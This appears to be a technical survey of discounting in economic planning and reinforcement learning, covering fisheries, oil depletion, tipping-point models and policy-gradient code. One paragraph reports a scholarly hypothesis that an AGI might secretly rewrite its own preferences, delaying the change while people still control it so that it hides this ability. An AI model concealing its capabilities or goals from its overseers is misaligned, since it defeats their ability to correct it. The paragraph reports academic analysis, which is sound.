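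No single discount factor is close enough to 1 for every problem. The threshold was 0.98 for the prize of 50 units, and it would be 0.9998 for a prize of 5,000. Chance can raise the threshold much further. Suppose an agent can take 1 unit and stop, or flip a fair coin once per step and collect 2 units after 20 heads in a row. Such a run takes about two million flips on average, so the agent chooses to flip only if its effective horizon is at least about two million steps, even though the MDP has just over twenty states. In 2023, Julien Grand-Clément and Marek Petrik derived a general upper bound on the threshold, based on the number of states and the precision of the rewards and probabilities. A designer who knows the whole MDP can therefore calculate a safe discount factor, but it may be too close to 1 to be practical.

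### A fixed horizon

A planner can also avoid infinite totals by giving every step full weight up to a final step H and ignoring everything afterwards. Anything left at H is then worthless to the planner, so it takes everything worth taking before then.

Ermon, Conrad and colleagues (2012), in *Playing games against nature*, found this effect in a model of the Pacific halibut fishery in the Gulf of Alaska. They fitted the model to data from 1975 to 2007 and computed the best 33-year plan, assuming the worst plausible conditions for the fish and a discount rate of 5 per cent. At first, the plan is to close the fishery until the stock exceeds 177 million pounds and then fish it down to 133 million. But in the last year the plan includes a large harvest, because there is no longer any reason to leave fish that could be caught at a profit. Ermon and colleagues call this an artefact of the finite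 horizon.

Their cost and price figures imply that fishing remains profitable until the stock falls to about 70 million pounds, or 14 per cent of carrying capacity. In the last year, only the cost of catching the remaining fish protects them. Yet that harvest brings in less than 8 per cent of the discounted revenue, so someone who checked only the total would hardly notice it.

A planner can avoid the final harvest by putting a value on the stock left at H. If that value is exactly what the stock would earn later under the best plan, the finite plan is the same as the endless one. Finding the exact value requires solving the endless problem first, but a rough value may be enough. Suppose the planner values every caught fish equally. Then counting each fish left in the sea, up to half the carrying capacity, as worth slightly more than a caught fish preserves the stock at its most productive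 level.

The alternative is a rolling horizon. The planner looks H steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again, so it never reaches the final step. Ermon and colleagues tried this with a horizon of 33 years. There was no final harvest, and discounted revenue was $874 million instead of $905 million. Part of the difference is presumably the value of the fish left in the sea at the end, which the comparison leaves out. Revenue at the historical harvest rates would have been $707 million.

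Two agents with the same effective horizon can behave very differently. The table compares a discount factor of 0.9 with two undiscounted cut-offs, one at a fixed date ten steps away and one always ten steps ahead. In the first row, η is 1. In the second row, the fish stock starts at its carrying capacity and can grow by up to 10 per cent a step, and each fish has the same value.

| Problem | γ = 0.9 | Fixed end at step 10 | Always looks 10 steps ahead |
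|---|---|---|---|
| Finite stock of oil | uses 10% of what is left each step | uses equal amounts, none left after step 10 | uses 10% of what is left each step |
| Fish | catches all at once | keeps half the capacity, catches all at step 10 | keeps half the capacity for ever |
| 1 unit per step, or 50 units and the end | takes 50 at once | takes 50 at step 10 | never takes the 50 |
| Prize worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … | takes 3/4 at step 3 | takes 10/11 at step 10 | never takes any prize |

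The difference arises because a discount factor reduces a reward's value with every step of delay, while a cut-off counts the reward in full up to the last step. An agent with a rolling cut-off can therefore conserve a stock that an equally far-sighted discounter would exhaust. For the same reason, it can postpone a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter show this for an agent that looks only two steps ahead, which always plans to collect the prize at the next step and never does. They note that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth work this way. Serious problems seem to be rare in these programs, presumably because few games reward endless postponement.

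### Discount rates that decline

Discount rates can also start high and fall as the delay grows. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, and experiments suggest that people discount in roughly this way. Averaging the views of experts who disagree about the right constant rate also produces a declining rate. If half of a panel favours 1 per cent and half 5 per cent, the average of the weights they give to future benefits is equivalent to a rate of 3 per cent over the next few months, 1.7 per cent over a century and 1.2 per cent over three centuries. Britain and France already use declining rates to evaluate public projects, according to *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems* (Strulik, 2017).

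But such a planner may change its mind, as Ramsey saw. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give an example in which a reward t days away is weighted by 1/(1+t). On Monday, 16 units on Tuesday are worth 8 and 30 units on Wednesday are worth 10, so the agent plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 units are worth 16 and the 30 are worth only 15, so it takes the 16.

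Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans are consistent in every environment if and only if the weights it uses later are proportional to the ones it started with. The choice between rewards at two dates depends on the ratio of their weights, so that ratio has to stay the same as the dates approach. If weights depend only on delay, the ratio between today and tomorrow must equal the ratio between any later pair of neighbouring days, so the discount factor must be constant. The economist Robert Strotz had found this in the 1950s. A fixed end date also keeps plans consistent, but a rolling horizon can make them inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little by changing its plans.

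A planner whose discount rate declines over time can use up a finite stock much faster than it planned if it keeps replanning. Suppose it gives utility t years away the weight 1/(1+0.05t)². Its discount rate starts at 10 per cent and falls to 5 per cent after 20 years and 1 per cent after 180. It values an endless steady stream at 20 years of utility, as does a planner with a constant rate of 5 per cent. With η = 1, it plans to have 29 per cent of its oil left after 50 years and 17 per cent after a century. But if it replans every year, starting again from the high initial rate, it uses 5 per cent of the remaining oil each year, the same as the planner with the constant rate. Only 8 per cent of the oil is then left after 50 years, and less than 1 per cent after a century.

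According to Strulik, Hepburn and colleagues found in 2010 that planners who are unaware of this inconsistency can drive a renewable resource to extinction. Strulik proposes tying the discount rate to the calendar date instead of the length of the delay. If the rate for 2050 is 5 per cent, it is the same whether people are planning in 2030 or in 2050. His weight for utility in year t is proportional to (1+αt)^(-β), where α is positive and β is greater than 1. The planner in the oil example uses this formula with α = 0.05 and β = 2, and would keep to its plan if it did not reset t to zero when it replanned.

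For a fishery with logistic growth, Strulik proves that this planner always ends up at the maximum sustainable yield and never causes extinction. If a whale population can grow by 4 per cent a year, a planner with a constant discount rate of 5 per cent eventually drives it to extinction. Under the declining schedule, the rate drops below 4 per cent after 30 years and continues towards zero, so in the long run the planner behaves as if it did not discount.

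This is a better outcome, but it depends on the logistic model, in which any remaining population can recover. If the population is just above a minimum viable size, catching the last whales at once can still be the best plan. A declining rate also doesn't prevent irreversible choices early on. The planner in the example would accept 50 units in year 0 to end a stream of 1 unit a year, because it values the stream at only 20. By year 30 it would value the stream at 50, but it would already have ended it.

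Miller and Yampolskiy consider what an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level abilities or better, might do if it knew its later self would disagree with it. It could rewrite its preferences so that the weight becomes 1/(1+t+m), where m is the time since the change. Its later self would then keep to the original plan, as in Strulik's proposal if year 0 is the date of the change. Or it could constrain its later self by leaving it with fewer resources, less information or less intelligence. It might also delay rewriting its preferences while people still control it, to avoid revealing that it can alter its own goals.

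Miller and Yampolskiy recommend that designers choose time-consistent preferences if they can. They also argue that a utility function that emerges unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But the proportion of possible functions that are inconsistent doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce, so their argument supports the recommendation better than the forecast.

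### Criteria that protect the far future

A planner can instead keep discounting and add a safeguard for later generations. In 1996 the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed judging plans by the sum of discounted utility and a measure of utility in the very long run. Shiell credits this criterion with ranking all plans and balancing the present against the future, but objects that it does not treat individuals or generations impartially.

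The second term makes no difference to a finite stock, because consumption has to approach zero in the long run under any plan. It does help with irreversible loss. At γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10, so without the second term the agent would give it up for a payoff of 50. With the second term, the agent refuses if long-run utility per step has a weight of more than 40. A larger weight protects against larger payoffs, but for any fixed weight, the agent would still accept the loss for a large enough payoff.

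In a fishery the two terms conflict. If the fish can grow by 10 per cent a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent, discounted utility is highest when the stock is kept at a quarter of the carrying capacity, while the long-run term is highest at half. The planner can satisfy the long-run term by rebuilding the stock at any date, however distant, and every 14 years of delay halves the discounted utility it gives up by rebuilding. It always gains by waiting a little longer, but it loses the long-run benefit if it never rebuilds. So there is no best plan, for much the same reason as with the postponed splurge.

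Geir Asheim and Tapan Mitra proposed a different safeguard, sustainable discounted utilitarianism, in 2010. It compares the present generation's utility, u, with W, the constant level of utility equivalent in value to everything that follows. If u is no higher than W, the plan's value is (1-γ)u + γW, as in ordinary discounting. If u is higher, the plan's value is just W. The planner can therefore demand less sacrifice from a poorer present for a richer future, but it gains nothing by taking from the future to enrich a present that is already better off.

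A planner who follows this rule never gives up a steady stream of benefits for a one-time gain, however large. In the fishery just described, if the stock is at 40 per cent of capacity, the planner keeps it there for ever, while an ordinary discounter would run it down to 25 per cent. But if the stock is already at 25 per cent, the planner leaves it there, because the discounted benefits of rebuilding don't justify the sacrifice needed now.

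The rule also requires the planner to ignore any extra consumption by a present generation that is better off than its successors, even if that leaves no less for them. With a finite stock of oil and no capital, the rule gives the planner no guidance because every way of using the oil has a value of zero, including burning it all on the first day. A plan's value can never exceed the value of the rest of the plan from any later date, which approaches zero as the oil runs down.

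## Is the discount factor in reinforcement learning a time preference?

Designers of reinforcement learning programs seldom choose a discount factor because they think later rewards matter less. Rawat writes that economists try to infer what people want from their behavior, while engineers usually take the objective as given and ask how to compute a good policy. Engineers often introduce the discount factor γ only at the computing stage. The economists' theorems still apply if the program finds the best policy for that γ, whatever the designer's reason for choosing it.

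### What designers use γ for

Sometimes γ is part of the goal. A program that manages money for a firm that borrows at 5 per cent a year should discount later earnings at that rate, and the theorems apply to it directly.

More often, γ keeps total reward over an endless future from becoming infinite. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls this use of discounting "a kind of mathematical hack". Discounting also makes learning converge. Many algorithms estimate a state's value as the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, so each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting that error to 1 per cent of its original size can take 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999, which is a practical reason to avoid very patient agents.

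The hack can change which policy is best. In an example from the same paper, an agent stands at one end of a row of six positions and is meant to reach the other end. The five steps cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, after which all costs stop, while staying put costs 1 unit per step forever. Without discounting, walking to the goal is better. If γ is below about 0.916, staying put has the lower discounted cost, so the agent never reaches the goal. It behaves like an impatient planner who puts off an unpleasant task, even though its designer discounted only to keep the sum finite. This is easy to miss because, according to *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), most papers use the same symbol for the best policy at a given γ and the best policy for the underlying problem.

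A lower γ also makes estimates of total reward less noisy, because rewards far in the future depend on many chance events and so vary widely from one trial to the next. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trained simulated robots with PPO, a popular learning algorithm, and scored them on total undiscounted reward. The best γ was always below 1. Noise was only part of the reason. When they gave the value estimator extra samples, which should have helped, performance held up at γ = 0.99 but dropped sharply in four of six tasks at γ = 1. They infer that long-run values are harder for neural networks to represent. A lower γ can also limit overfitting, because an agent with little data makes errors that compound over a long plan. A designer who lowers γ for these reasons may get an impatient agent without wanting one. The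 theorems then describe which way the agent will err, for example by using up a stock too early.

Finally, γ can stand in for a chance of termination. As with humanity's hazard rate, an agent that does not discount, but whose run ends with probability 1-γ after each step, makes the same choices as a discounting agent. The effective horizon is then the expected number of steps in which it collects rewards. Adam Shwartz discussed this equivalence in *Death and Discounting* (2001). The theorems also apply when the discount represents danger rather than impatience, but only if the agent can't affect the danger. An agent might give up some reward to reduce a real hazard, but no action can reduce a hazard that exists only as a number in the training code.

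### Does rationality require a fixed γ?

Koopmans derived a constant discount factor for plans whose results are certain. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asked what follows for an agent whose actions have uncertain results. Four of Pitis's seven axioms are the standard ones for expected utility. Of the other three, one is that actions the agent will never get to take make no difference. A second, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans for tomorrow the same way before and after it commits to today's action. The third is that following a plan for long enough is nearly as good as following it forever.

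Now fix today's state s and action a. Today's utilities and tomorrow's expected utilities must rank all of tomorrow's plans, and all gambles over them, in the same way. Two such scales can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so

utility today = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × expected utility tomorrow.

R is the reward and Γ is the discount factor. The axioms allow Γ to vary from state to state and even to be 1 or more, provided that rewards are still discounted in the long run.

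Pitis gives an example that no fixed γ fits. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the high path 50 and on the middle path 0. Pitis also assigns plausible values to several plans that involve jumping down. With one state per path and γ = 0.9, rewards that fit those plans make staying on the high path worth -30 and staying on the middle path worth -20, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs at every γ below 1. Earlier theorists had ruled out factors above 1 by imagining an agent that repeats one action forever. Pitis reasonably replies that an agent need not have preferences about impossible histories, such as a chess game in which White makes the same opening move on every turn.

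The argument for a fixed γ is that it does no harm if the agent behaves optimally. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, a designer can choose rewards that leave the best policy and its value unchanged. For example, an agent might value continuing forever at 100 and ending the process at 50. A designer could set γ to zero and give an immediate reward of 100 for continuing and 50 for ending, and the agent would still continue forever. We therefore can't infer an agent's patience from γ alone. The economic theorems compare planners who have the same utility function but different discount rates, so we can't use them to compare two programs whose rewards also differ.

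Real agents rarely find the best policy, and the adjusted rewards may rank imperfect policies wrongly. This is a reason to let γ vary, and researchers are still developing methods that do so. *AdaGamma* (2026), for example, makes the discount depend on the state.

### When no policy is best

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, make a more basic objection about tasks that never end or restart. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately in every state. But a neural network that handles a vast number of states can't represent every policy, and there may be no policy it can represent that is best in every state. For example, one policy might be worth 10 in state A and 5 in state B, and another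 6 in A and 9 in B. Ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give each state.

One obvious option is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run, but γ then has no effect on which policy is best. If the agent's current state is drawn from this long-run distribution, so are its later states, and it expects the same average reward r at every step. The expected discounted sum is then r/(1-γ), which is highest for the policy with the highest average reward, whatever the value of γ. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximise average reward directly and treat γ, if they use it at all, as a setting of the algorithm. They add that common algorithms don't maximise this average. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 several steps later, and at a low γ these algorithms learn to take the 1.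 Raising γ until the policy is Blackwell optimal would fix this, but nobody knows the required value in advance, and learning becomes unstable as γ nears 1.

An economist could answer that the planner's current state is the one that counts. Naik and colleagues reject this because a long-lived agent may never return to its starting state. That is a good reason when the agent is a program that routes internet traffic, but a poor one when the agent manages a fishery, which it can destroy only once. Their argument shows that a constant γ no longer guarantees consistency when the agent can't represent every policy. An agent that starts in state A would choose the policy worth 10 there and regret it on reaching B.

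### The weight that the code leaves out

Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, adjust a policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. To maximise discounted reward from the start, the adjustment for an action at step t should be proportional to γᵗ × Q, where Q is the expected discounted reward from step t onwards. Most code keeps Q but leaves out γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, γᵗ is only 0.0066 by step 500, so the correct method would learn almost nothing from that step, while the usual code gives it full weight. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all eight leave out γᵗ. Only one of the papers that introduced these algorithms mentions the omission.

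Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective. In their example, an agent moves to a second state with probability p, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state, it picks an action worth 1 unit with probability q, and otherwise gets nothing. Each probability has its own parameter. The update changes the first parameter in proportion to γp'q and the second in proportion to pq', where p' and q' are the rates at which p and q rise with their parameters. If these two terms formed the gradient of one objective, the rate at which the first term changes with the second parameter, γp'q', would have to equal the rate at which the second term changes with the first parameter, p'q', which happens only if γ = 1.

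This need not do harm. Both pushes in the example are positive for any γ above zero, so the agent still learns to collect the reward. In another example, where γ is zero and a single parameter governs the agent's choice in every state, the agent learns the worst possible policy. Always choosing the first action brings rewards of 1, -2 and 100, and always choosing the second brings -1, 2 and -100. The first action is therefore better whether the goal is to maximize the first reward or the total. But the usual code compares immediate rewards at each step and gives the steps equal weight. The first action is 2 units better at the start and 4 units worse at the next step, so the agent learns always to choose the second. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for long tasks at γ = 0.99. In a 2026 revision they caution that their theorem covers the plain update and does not automatically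 extend to algorithms that modify it, such as PPO.

This example goes wrong because of the shared parameter. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) traces the general fault to the update, which ignores how a change of policy alters which states the agent visits. That matters less if the agent can choose separately in every state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, prove that the usual update then reaches the highest possible discounted reward, provided that the agent can start in any state and some other standard conditions hold. The weights on states don't matter here because one policy is best in all of them. For more general policies, they show that the gap between the usual update direction and the correct one shrinks at least in proportion to 1-γ as γ approaches 1.

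*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) suggests treating the usual update as an approximation to one that maximises undiscounted reward. The error is at most a constant times 1-γ. So if a designer makes the updates smaller over time, and shrinks the gap between γ and 1 at least as fast, training ends up at a policy that no small change can improve. But the constant can be very large in long episodes, so we can infer little from this result about training at a fixed γ of 0.99.

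Experiments suggest that leaving out the weight often helps. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a corrected version that includes the weight on 12 tasks, measuring discounted reward. Ordinary PPO scored higher on eight of them, apparently because late steps helped the network learn useful features. They then reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, when rewards hardly affected the discounted score. The corrected version now scored much higher on 10 of the 12 tasks, because ordinary PPO was learning from the misleading late steps.

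The theorems about exhaustion and risk should therefore describe a policy-gradient agent fairly well if its policy is flexible enough to take the best action in every state. An agent with a more limited policy may optimize neither the discounted objective nor the undiscounted one.

### When the clock runs out

Most training happens in episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the outcome depends on whether the code treats the time limit as a terminal state.

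If the task does end then, the agent should know how much time is left. Suppose it can wait for no reward or jump into a trap, which earns 1 unit at once and loses 1 unit at every later step. The agent does best to wait until the last step and then jump, but if it doesn't know how much time is left, it does best never to jump. Pardo and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When the robot had access to the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, much as the planned halibut fishery took a large harvest in its last year.

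If the task is supposed to continue past the time limit, treating the limit as the end of the task gives the agent a false hazard. An agent that stays in one place throughout a 200-step episode sees its run end there once in 200 steps, which at γ = 0.99 shortens its effective horizon from 100 steps to about 67. The false hazard also depends on behaviour, because an agent that leaves a place early never sees a run end there.

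The remedy is to add the estimated value of the last state when time runs out, as if the episode had continued. One test used a grid with a prize of 50 in one corner and a prize of 20 in the opposite corner, and episodes of three steps. The agent learned to head for the larger prize from anywhere with the remedy, but went for whichever prize was closer without it. The one-legged robot, trained with the remedy in episodes of 200 time steps, could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

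### From steps to years

A discount factor means little until we know how long a step lasts. With N steps a year, the annual discount rate is

ρ = -N ln γ.

If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a reward a year away has a weight of 0.026, and the discount rate is 367 per cent a year. A rate of 2 per cent a year would require a γ of about 0.999945.

| Length of a step | Time for the weight to halve at γ = 0.99 | Discount rate per year at γ = 0.99 | γ needed for 2% a year |
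|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 69 minutes | 528,000% | 0.99999996 |
| Hour | 2.9 days | 8,800% | 0.9999977 |
| Day | 69 days | 367% | 0.999945 |
| Week | 16 months | 52% | 0.99962 |
| Year | 69 years | 1.0% | 0.980 |

If each step is a year, γ = 0.99 means a discount rate of about 1 per cent a year, which is within the range that economists debate for climate change. With daily steps, the same γ gives an annual rate hundreds of times higher than any in that debate. If whales can multiply by 4 per cent a year and cost nothing to catch, a program that sets the catch every day will take them all unless γ is above 0.99989. If γ is instead read as the chance of surviving each step, 0.99 a day means a 97 per cent chance that the program is terminated within a year, which is realistic only if someone will probably switch it off in that time.

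These rates can be harmless in short tasks. The hopping robot takes a step about every seven milliseconds, so γ = 0.99 gives it an effective horizon of less than a second, long enough to learn not to fall. Using the same setting for decisions whose results take months causes problems. Raising γ to roughly match the economists' discount rates would make learning slow. At γ = 0.999945, cutting the error in the value estimates to 1 per cent takes about 84,000 rounds of updates. Small changes in γ near 1 also have large effects. Pitis points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant, endless stream of rewards worth over 10 per cent more.

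### Training discount and learned behaviour

Unless the trained policy plans ahead with γ when it acts, γ is only part of how it was trained. The policy may therefore act more patiently than its training discount suggests. The robot keeps hopping for two hours because staying upright for the next second also helps it stay upright for the next hour. The training discount matters more when an early gain leads to a later loss, because training with a short horizon puts little weight on that loss.

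A γ close to 1 does not guarantee patience. If every episode ends after 200 steps and the code treats this as a real ending, the agent learns nothing about damage that appears at step 300. γ also need not reflect how patient the designer is. Zhang and colleagues note that most practitioners judge their programs by total undiscounted reward, so they may pick a γ of 0.99 because it gives the best total.

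Observing a trained system may not be enough to determine how patient it is. Tannira and Bettencourt show that an agent whose rewards grow slowly makes the same choices as one that discounts faster. A program that sells its stock early may be impatient, or it may have learned that the stock hardly grows. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to offer the program choices between earlier and later rewards whose sizes it already knows.

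## Do reinforcement learning agents with low discount factors exhaust or collapse their environment?

In the economists' theorems, the planner knows how its resource grows, usually acts alone and always finds the best plan. An MDP can reproduce these conditions, and if a program solves it exactly, a low γ has the effects that the theorems predict. Clark's impatient whale hunter still takes the last whale if catching it is profitable. A learning agent starts without knowing how the resource grows, so it has to try actions to find out what they do. It estimates their value from limited data and does not know where a tipping point lies until something has crossed it. It may therefore ruin its environment for reasons unrelated to γ.

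### A tipping point with an exact solution

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, studied a two-state MDP in which an agent can damage its environment and wait for it to recover. The environment is either prosperous or degraded, and the agent can put low or high pressure on it. In the prosperous state, low pressure gives a reward of *a*, which is between 0 and 1, and keeps the environment prosperous. High pressure gives a reward of 1, but with probability *q* the environment collapses and the agent gets nothing on that step. In the degraded state, the agent gets no reward, and the environment recovers with probability *z* per step under low pressure but never under high pressure.

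The two relevant policies are a cautious one, which always applies low pressure, and a risky one, which applies high pressure while the environment is prosperous and low pressure while it is degraded.

Let V be the discounted value of the risky policy in the prosperous state and D its value in the degraded state. Then

V = (1-q)(1 + γV) + qγD and D = γ(zV + (1-z)D).

The second equation gives D = γzV/(1-γ+γz). Substituting this into the first gives V, and comparing V with a/(1-γ), the value of always being cautious, shows that the risky policy is optimal when

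q ≤ (1-a)(1-γ+γz)/(1-γ+γz+aγ).

If recovery is impossible, z is zero and this is the limit on repeated risks of permanent ruin. The table gives the highest collapse probability per step at which the risky policy is optimal when the cautious policy yields half as much reward.

| Discount factor γ | No recovery | Recovery probability 2% | Recovery probability 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
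| 0.5 | 33% | 34% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 10% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.99% | 2.8% | 15% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.9% | 14% |

A less patient agent accepts more risk in every column, but patience matters much less when the environment recovers quickly. With a recovery probability of 20 per cent, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the limit only from 19 to 15 per cent, whereas without recovery it cuts the limit to about a ninth of its value. At the same 20 per cent recovery probability, an agent that does not discount still accepts a 14 per cent chance of collapse per step, even though this leaves the environment degraded 42 per cent of the time.

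### Optimal, sustainable and safe

Barfuss and colleagues compare three standards for a policy. A policy is optimal if it maximizes expected discounted reward. It is sustainable if its value, expressed as a reward per step, is at least a chosen acceptable minimum in every state that the agent keeps visiting. It is safe if the agent ends up only in the prosperous state.

The cautious policy is always safe, and it is sustainable if its reward, a, is at least the minimum. The risky policy is never safe, however small the chance of collapse. It can be sustainable, but only if the agent gives future rewards enough weight for the eventual recovery to make up for the time spent in the degraded state.

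Under this last condition, whether a policy counts as sustainable can depend on the agent's patience even when its conduct stays the same. Suppose that a is 0.5, the minimum is 0.3, and the probabilities of collapse and recovery are 10 and 20 per cent. The risky policy is then optimal at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the environment is degraded a third of the time in both cases. But the degraded state is worth only 0.14 per step at γ = 0.5, which makes the policy unsustainable, and 0.44 at γ = 0.9, which makes it sustainable. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles "weak sustainability", which judges a path by people's welfare and not by the condition of nature. How often the environment collapses is therefore a better measure of whether impatient agents do more damage.

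A policy can meet any combination of the three standards, including none of them. When Barfuss and colleagues varied all five parameters evenly between 0 and 1, a policy met either all three standards or none in about 45 per cent of the parameter space. In the most common conflict, a risky policy was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. These shares of the parameter space do not estimate how often real decisions go wrong. For example, half of the space has a γ below 0.5, which means an effective horizon of less than two steps.

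Optimal and safe policies still conflict at γ = 1. In the example above, an agent that does not discount earns an average of 0.6 per step from the risky policy and 0.5 from the cautious one, so it chooses the risky one. But this conflict depends on the environment being able to recover. If a collapse is permanent, an agent this patient never risks it, so its optimal policy is also safe.

Barfuss and colleagues also applied their model to three real systems, using rough estimates of how long each takes to collapse under high pressure and to recover. Their formula implies a discount rate below which caution is optimal. The table is based on the assumptions that each step is a year, that caution brings half the reward of risk, and that the climate never recovers.

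| System | Average time to collapse | Average time to recover | Caution is optimal if γ exceeds | Discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, faster collapse | 30 years | never | 0.967 | 3.4% |
| Climate, slower collapse | 50 years | never | 0.980 | 2.0% |
| Fishery | 20 years | 50 years | 0.968 | 3.2% |
| Farmland | 100 years | 300 years | 0.993 | 0.7% |

Stern's ρ of 0.1 per cent would protect all of these, and Nordhaus's 1 per cent would protect all but the farmland, because its collapse is so far away. The thresholds are sensitive to how much reward the cautious policy gives up. For the slower climate collapse, the critical discount rate is 0.9 per cent if caution yields 30 per cent as much reward as risk, and 4.8 per cent if it yields 70 per cent as much. Barfuss and colleagues therefore treat the exercise as qualitative. They conclude that optimising welfare probably favours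 the risky policy for farmland, could favour either policy for fisheries, and may be near the boundary between the two for the climate.

### What a learner does not know

The agents in that model don't have to learn anything. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) instead studies agents that start without knowing the rewards or the probabilities and learn about them only by acting.

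Suppose that high pressure has a 1 per cent chance per step of causing a permanent collapse, and that caution yields half as much reward. An agent with γ = 0.999 should be cautious, because it should accept a risk of at most 0.1 per cent per step. But a learner that has applied high pressure 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of having seen no collapse. If so, high pressure has yielded twice the reward and done no harm in its experience, and a higher γ does not help, because the agent has seen no loss to weigh. Unless its designer has built in some caution about dangers it has not yet met, even a patient learner keeps applying high pressure until the environment collapses.

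Exploration adds a further risk. A common method has the agent choose a random action on a small fraction of steps, say 1 per cent. If there are two actions, an agent that has already learned to be cautious still applies high pressure on one step in 200. If high pressure causes collapse one time in ten, the environment collapses about once in 2,000 steps, whatever the value of γ. The harm is modest if the environment can recover, but otherwise the agent will eventually destroy it unless exploration stops.

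Barfuss, Donges and Kurths exclude states that an agent can never leave, so their theory of learning does not cover permanent collapse. The exclusion is mathematically convenient, but it leaves out the case in which mistakes do the most harm. Designers usually avoid permanent collapse during training by using a simulator, which they can restart each time the environment collapses. The agent can then learn about a catastrophe by causing it many times, provided that the simulator places the tipping point correctly.

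An agent that cannot fully observe its state may do better with a lower γ. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to cross a small grid to a square with a reward of 1 while avoiding a neighbouring square with a reward of −1. When the agent could observe which square it was on, it did well with γ = 0.99 and little exploration. When it could only detect whether there were walls to its east and west, it got more reward with γ = 0.4 and more exploration. They suggest that valuing distant rewards cannot help an agent that is unable to identify its position. An agent that also remembered its last action did best with a high γ.

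This experiment does vary γ, but the agent has no resource to exhaust. Barfuss and Mann also trained an agent to harvest a stock with logistic growth, and examined how finely the agent should perceive the size of the stock. In their example, treating several neighbouring stock levels as one could lead to a better outcome in less training time. The optimal harvest in that model depends on γ, as in the economists' fisheries, but a learner's harvest also depends on what it can perceive.

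### Learning to manage a simulated Earth

Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) gave a learning agent control of a simplified world economy in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate the value of actions, so it can handle far more situations than a table could list. The smaller of their two models tracks atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. The agent can support renewables through taxes and subsidies, halve the economy's basic growth rate, or do both or neither. An episode ends early if carbon rises above a set limit or output falls below a set minimum.

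The agent learned to stay within the limits, and it found routes that an earlier study using a different method had ruled out. It typically slowed growth and supported renewables at the start, then stopped slowing growth before output fell too low. The discount factor was 0.96, which gives an effective horizon of 25 steps.

One of the reward functions paid 1 unit for every step within the limits. Under that reward, staying within the limits forever earns the highest possible total at every γ above zero, and even an impatient agent gains nothing by breaking a limit. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a γ of 0.96 is patient enough to protect an environment. In the economists' models, the agent has to give something up to conserve.

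The agent's outcome depended on the reward function. When Strnad and colleagues rewarded it for distance from the limits, it always headed for a future with abundant renewable energy and no excess carbon. When they rewarded it only for survival, it sometimes ended up in a fossil-fuelled economy close to the limits, which needed constant management and could never reach the better future. The survival reward is the same for both outcomes, so raising γ would not make the agent prefer the better one.

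Their second model has seven variables, including population, capital and temperature, and runs for up to 500 years. Partway through training, the agent often did nothing between years 20 and 60, which kept the world within its limits for a while but led to a breach of the carbon limit after year 100. The agent learned to act early only after many more episodes. γ was the same throughout, so this change came from learning and not from weaker discounting. A low γ may still have made it harder to learn to act early. If a step is a year and the reward is 1 for each year of survival, avoiding a breach in year 100 raises the discounted total by only 1.7 per cent, which a neural network's errors can easily hide.

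With more training, the agent's success declined again. Strnad and colleagues suggest that its store of past experience had filled up with the later years of successful runs, so it forgot how to handle the early years, which determined whether a run succeeded. An agent can therefore start wrecking an environment it had learned to preserve, even if its discount factor stays the same.

Strnad and colleagues tried different values of γ while tuning the program, but they report results only for 0.96. They compare network designs, levels of noise and what the agent can observe. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of γ on collapse.

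The two-state model suggests a way to isolate the effect of γ. If the cautious action earns half the reward of the risky one, and the probabilities of collapse and recovery are 17 and 20 per cent, the risky policy is worth 7 per cent more than the cautious one at γ = 0.9 and 8 per cent less at γ = 0.99. Two learners that differ only in having these values of γ should therefore end up with different policies. If both ended up taking the risk, the cause would be a failure of learning.

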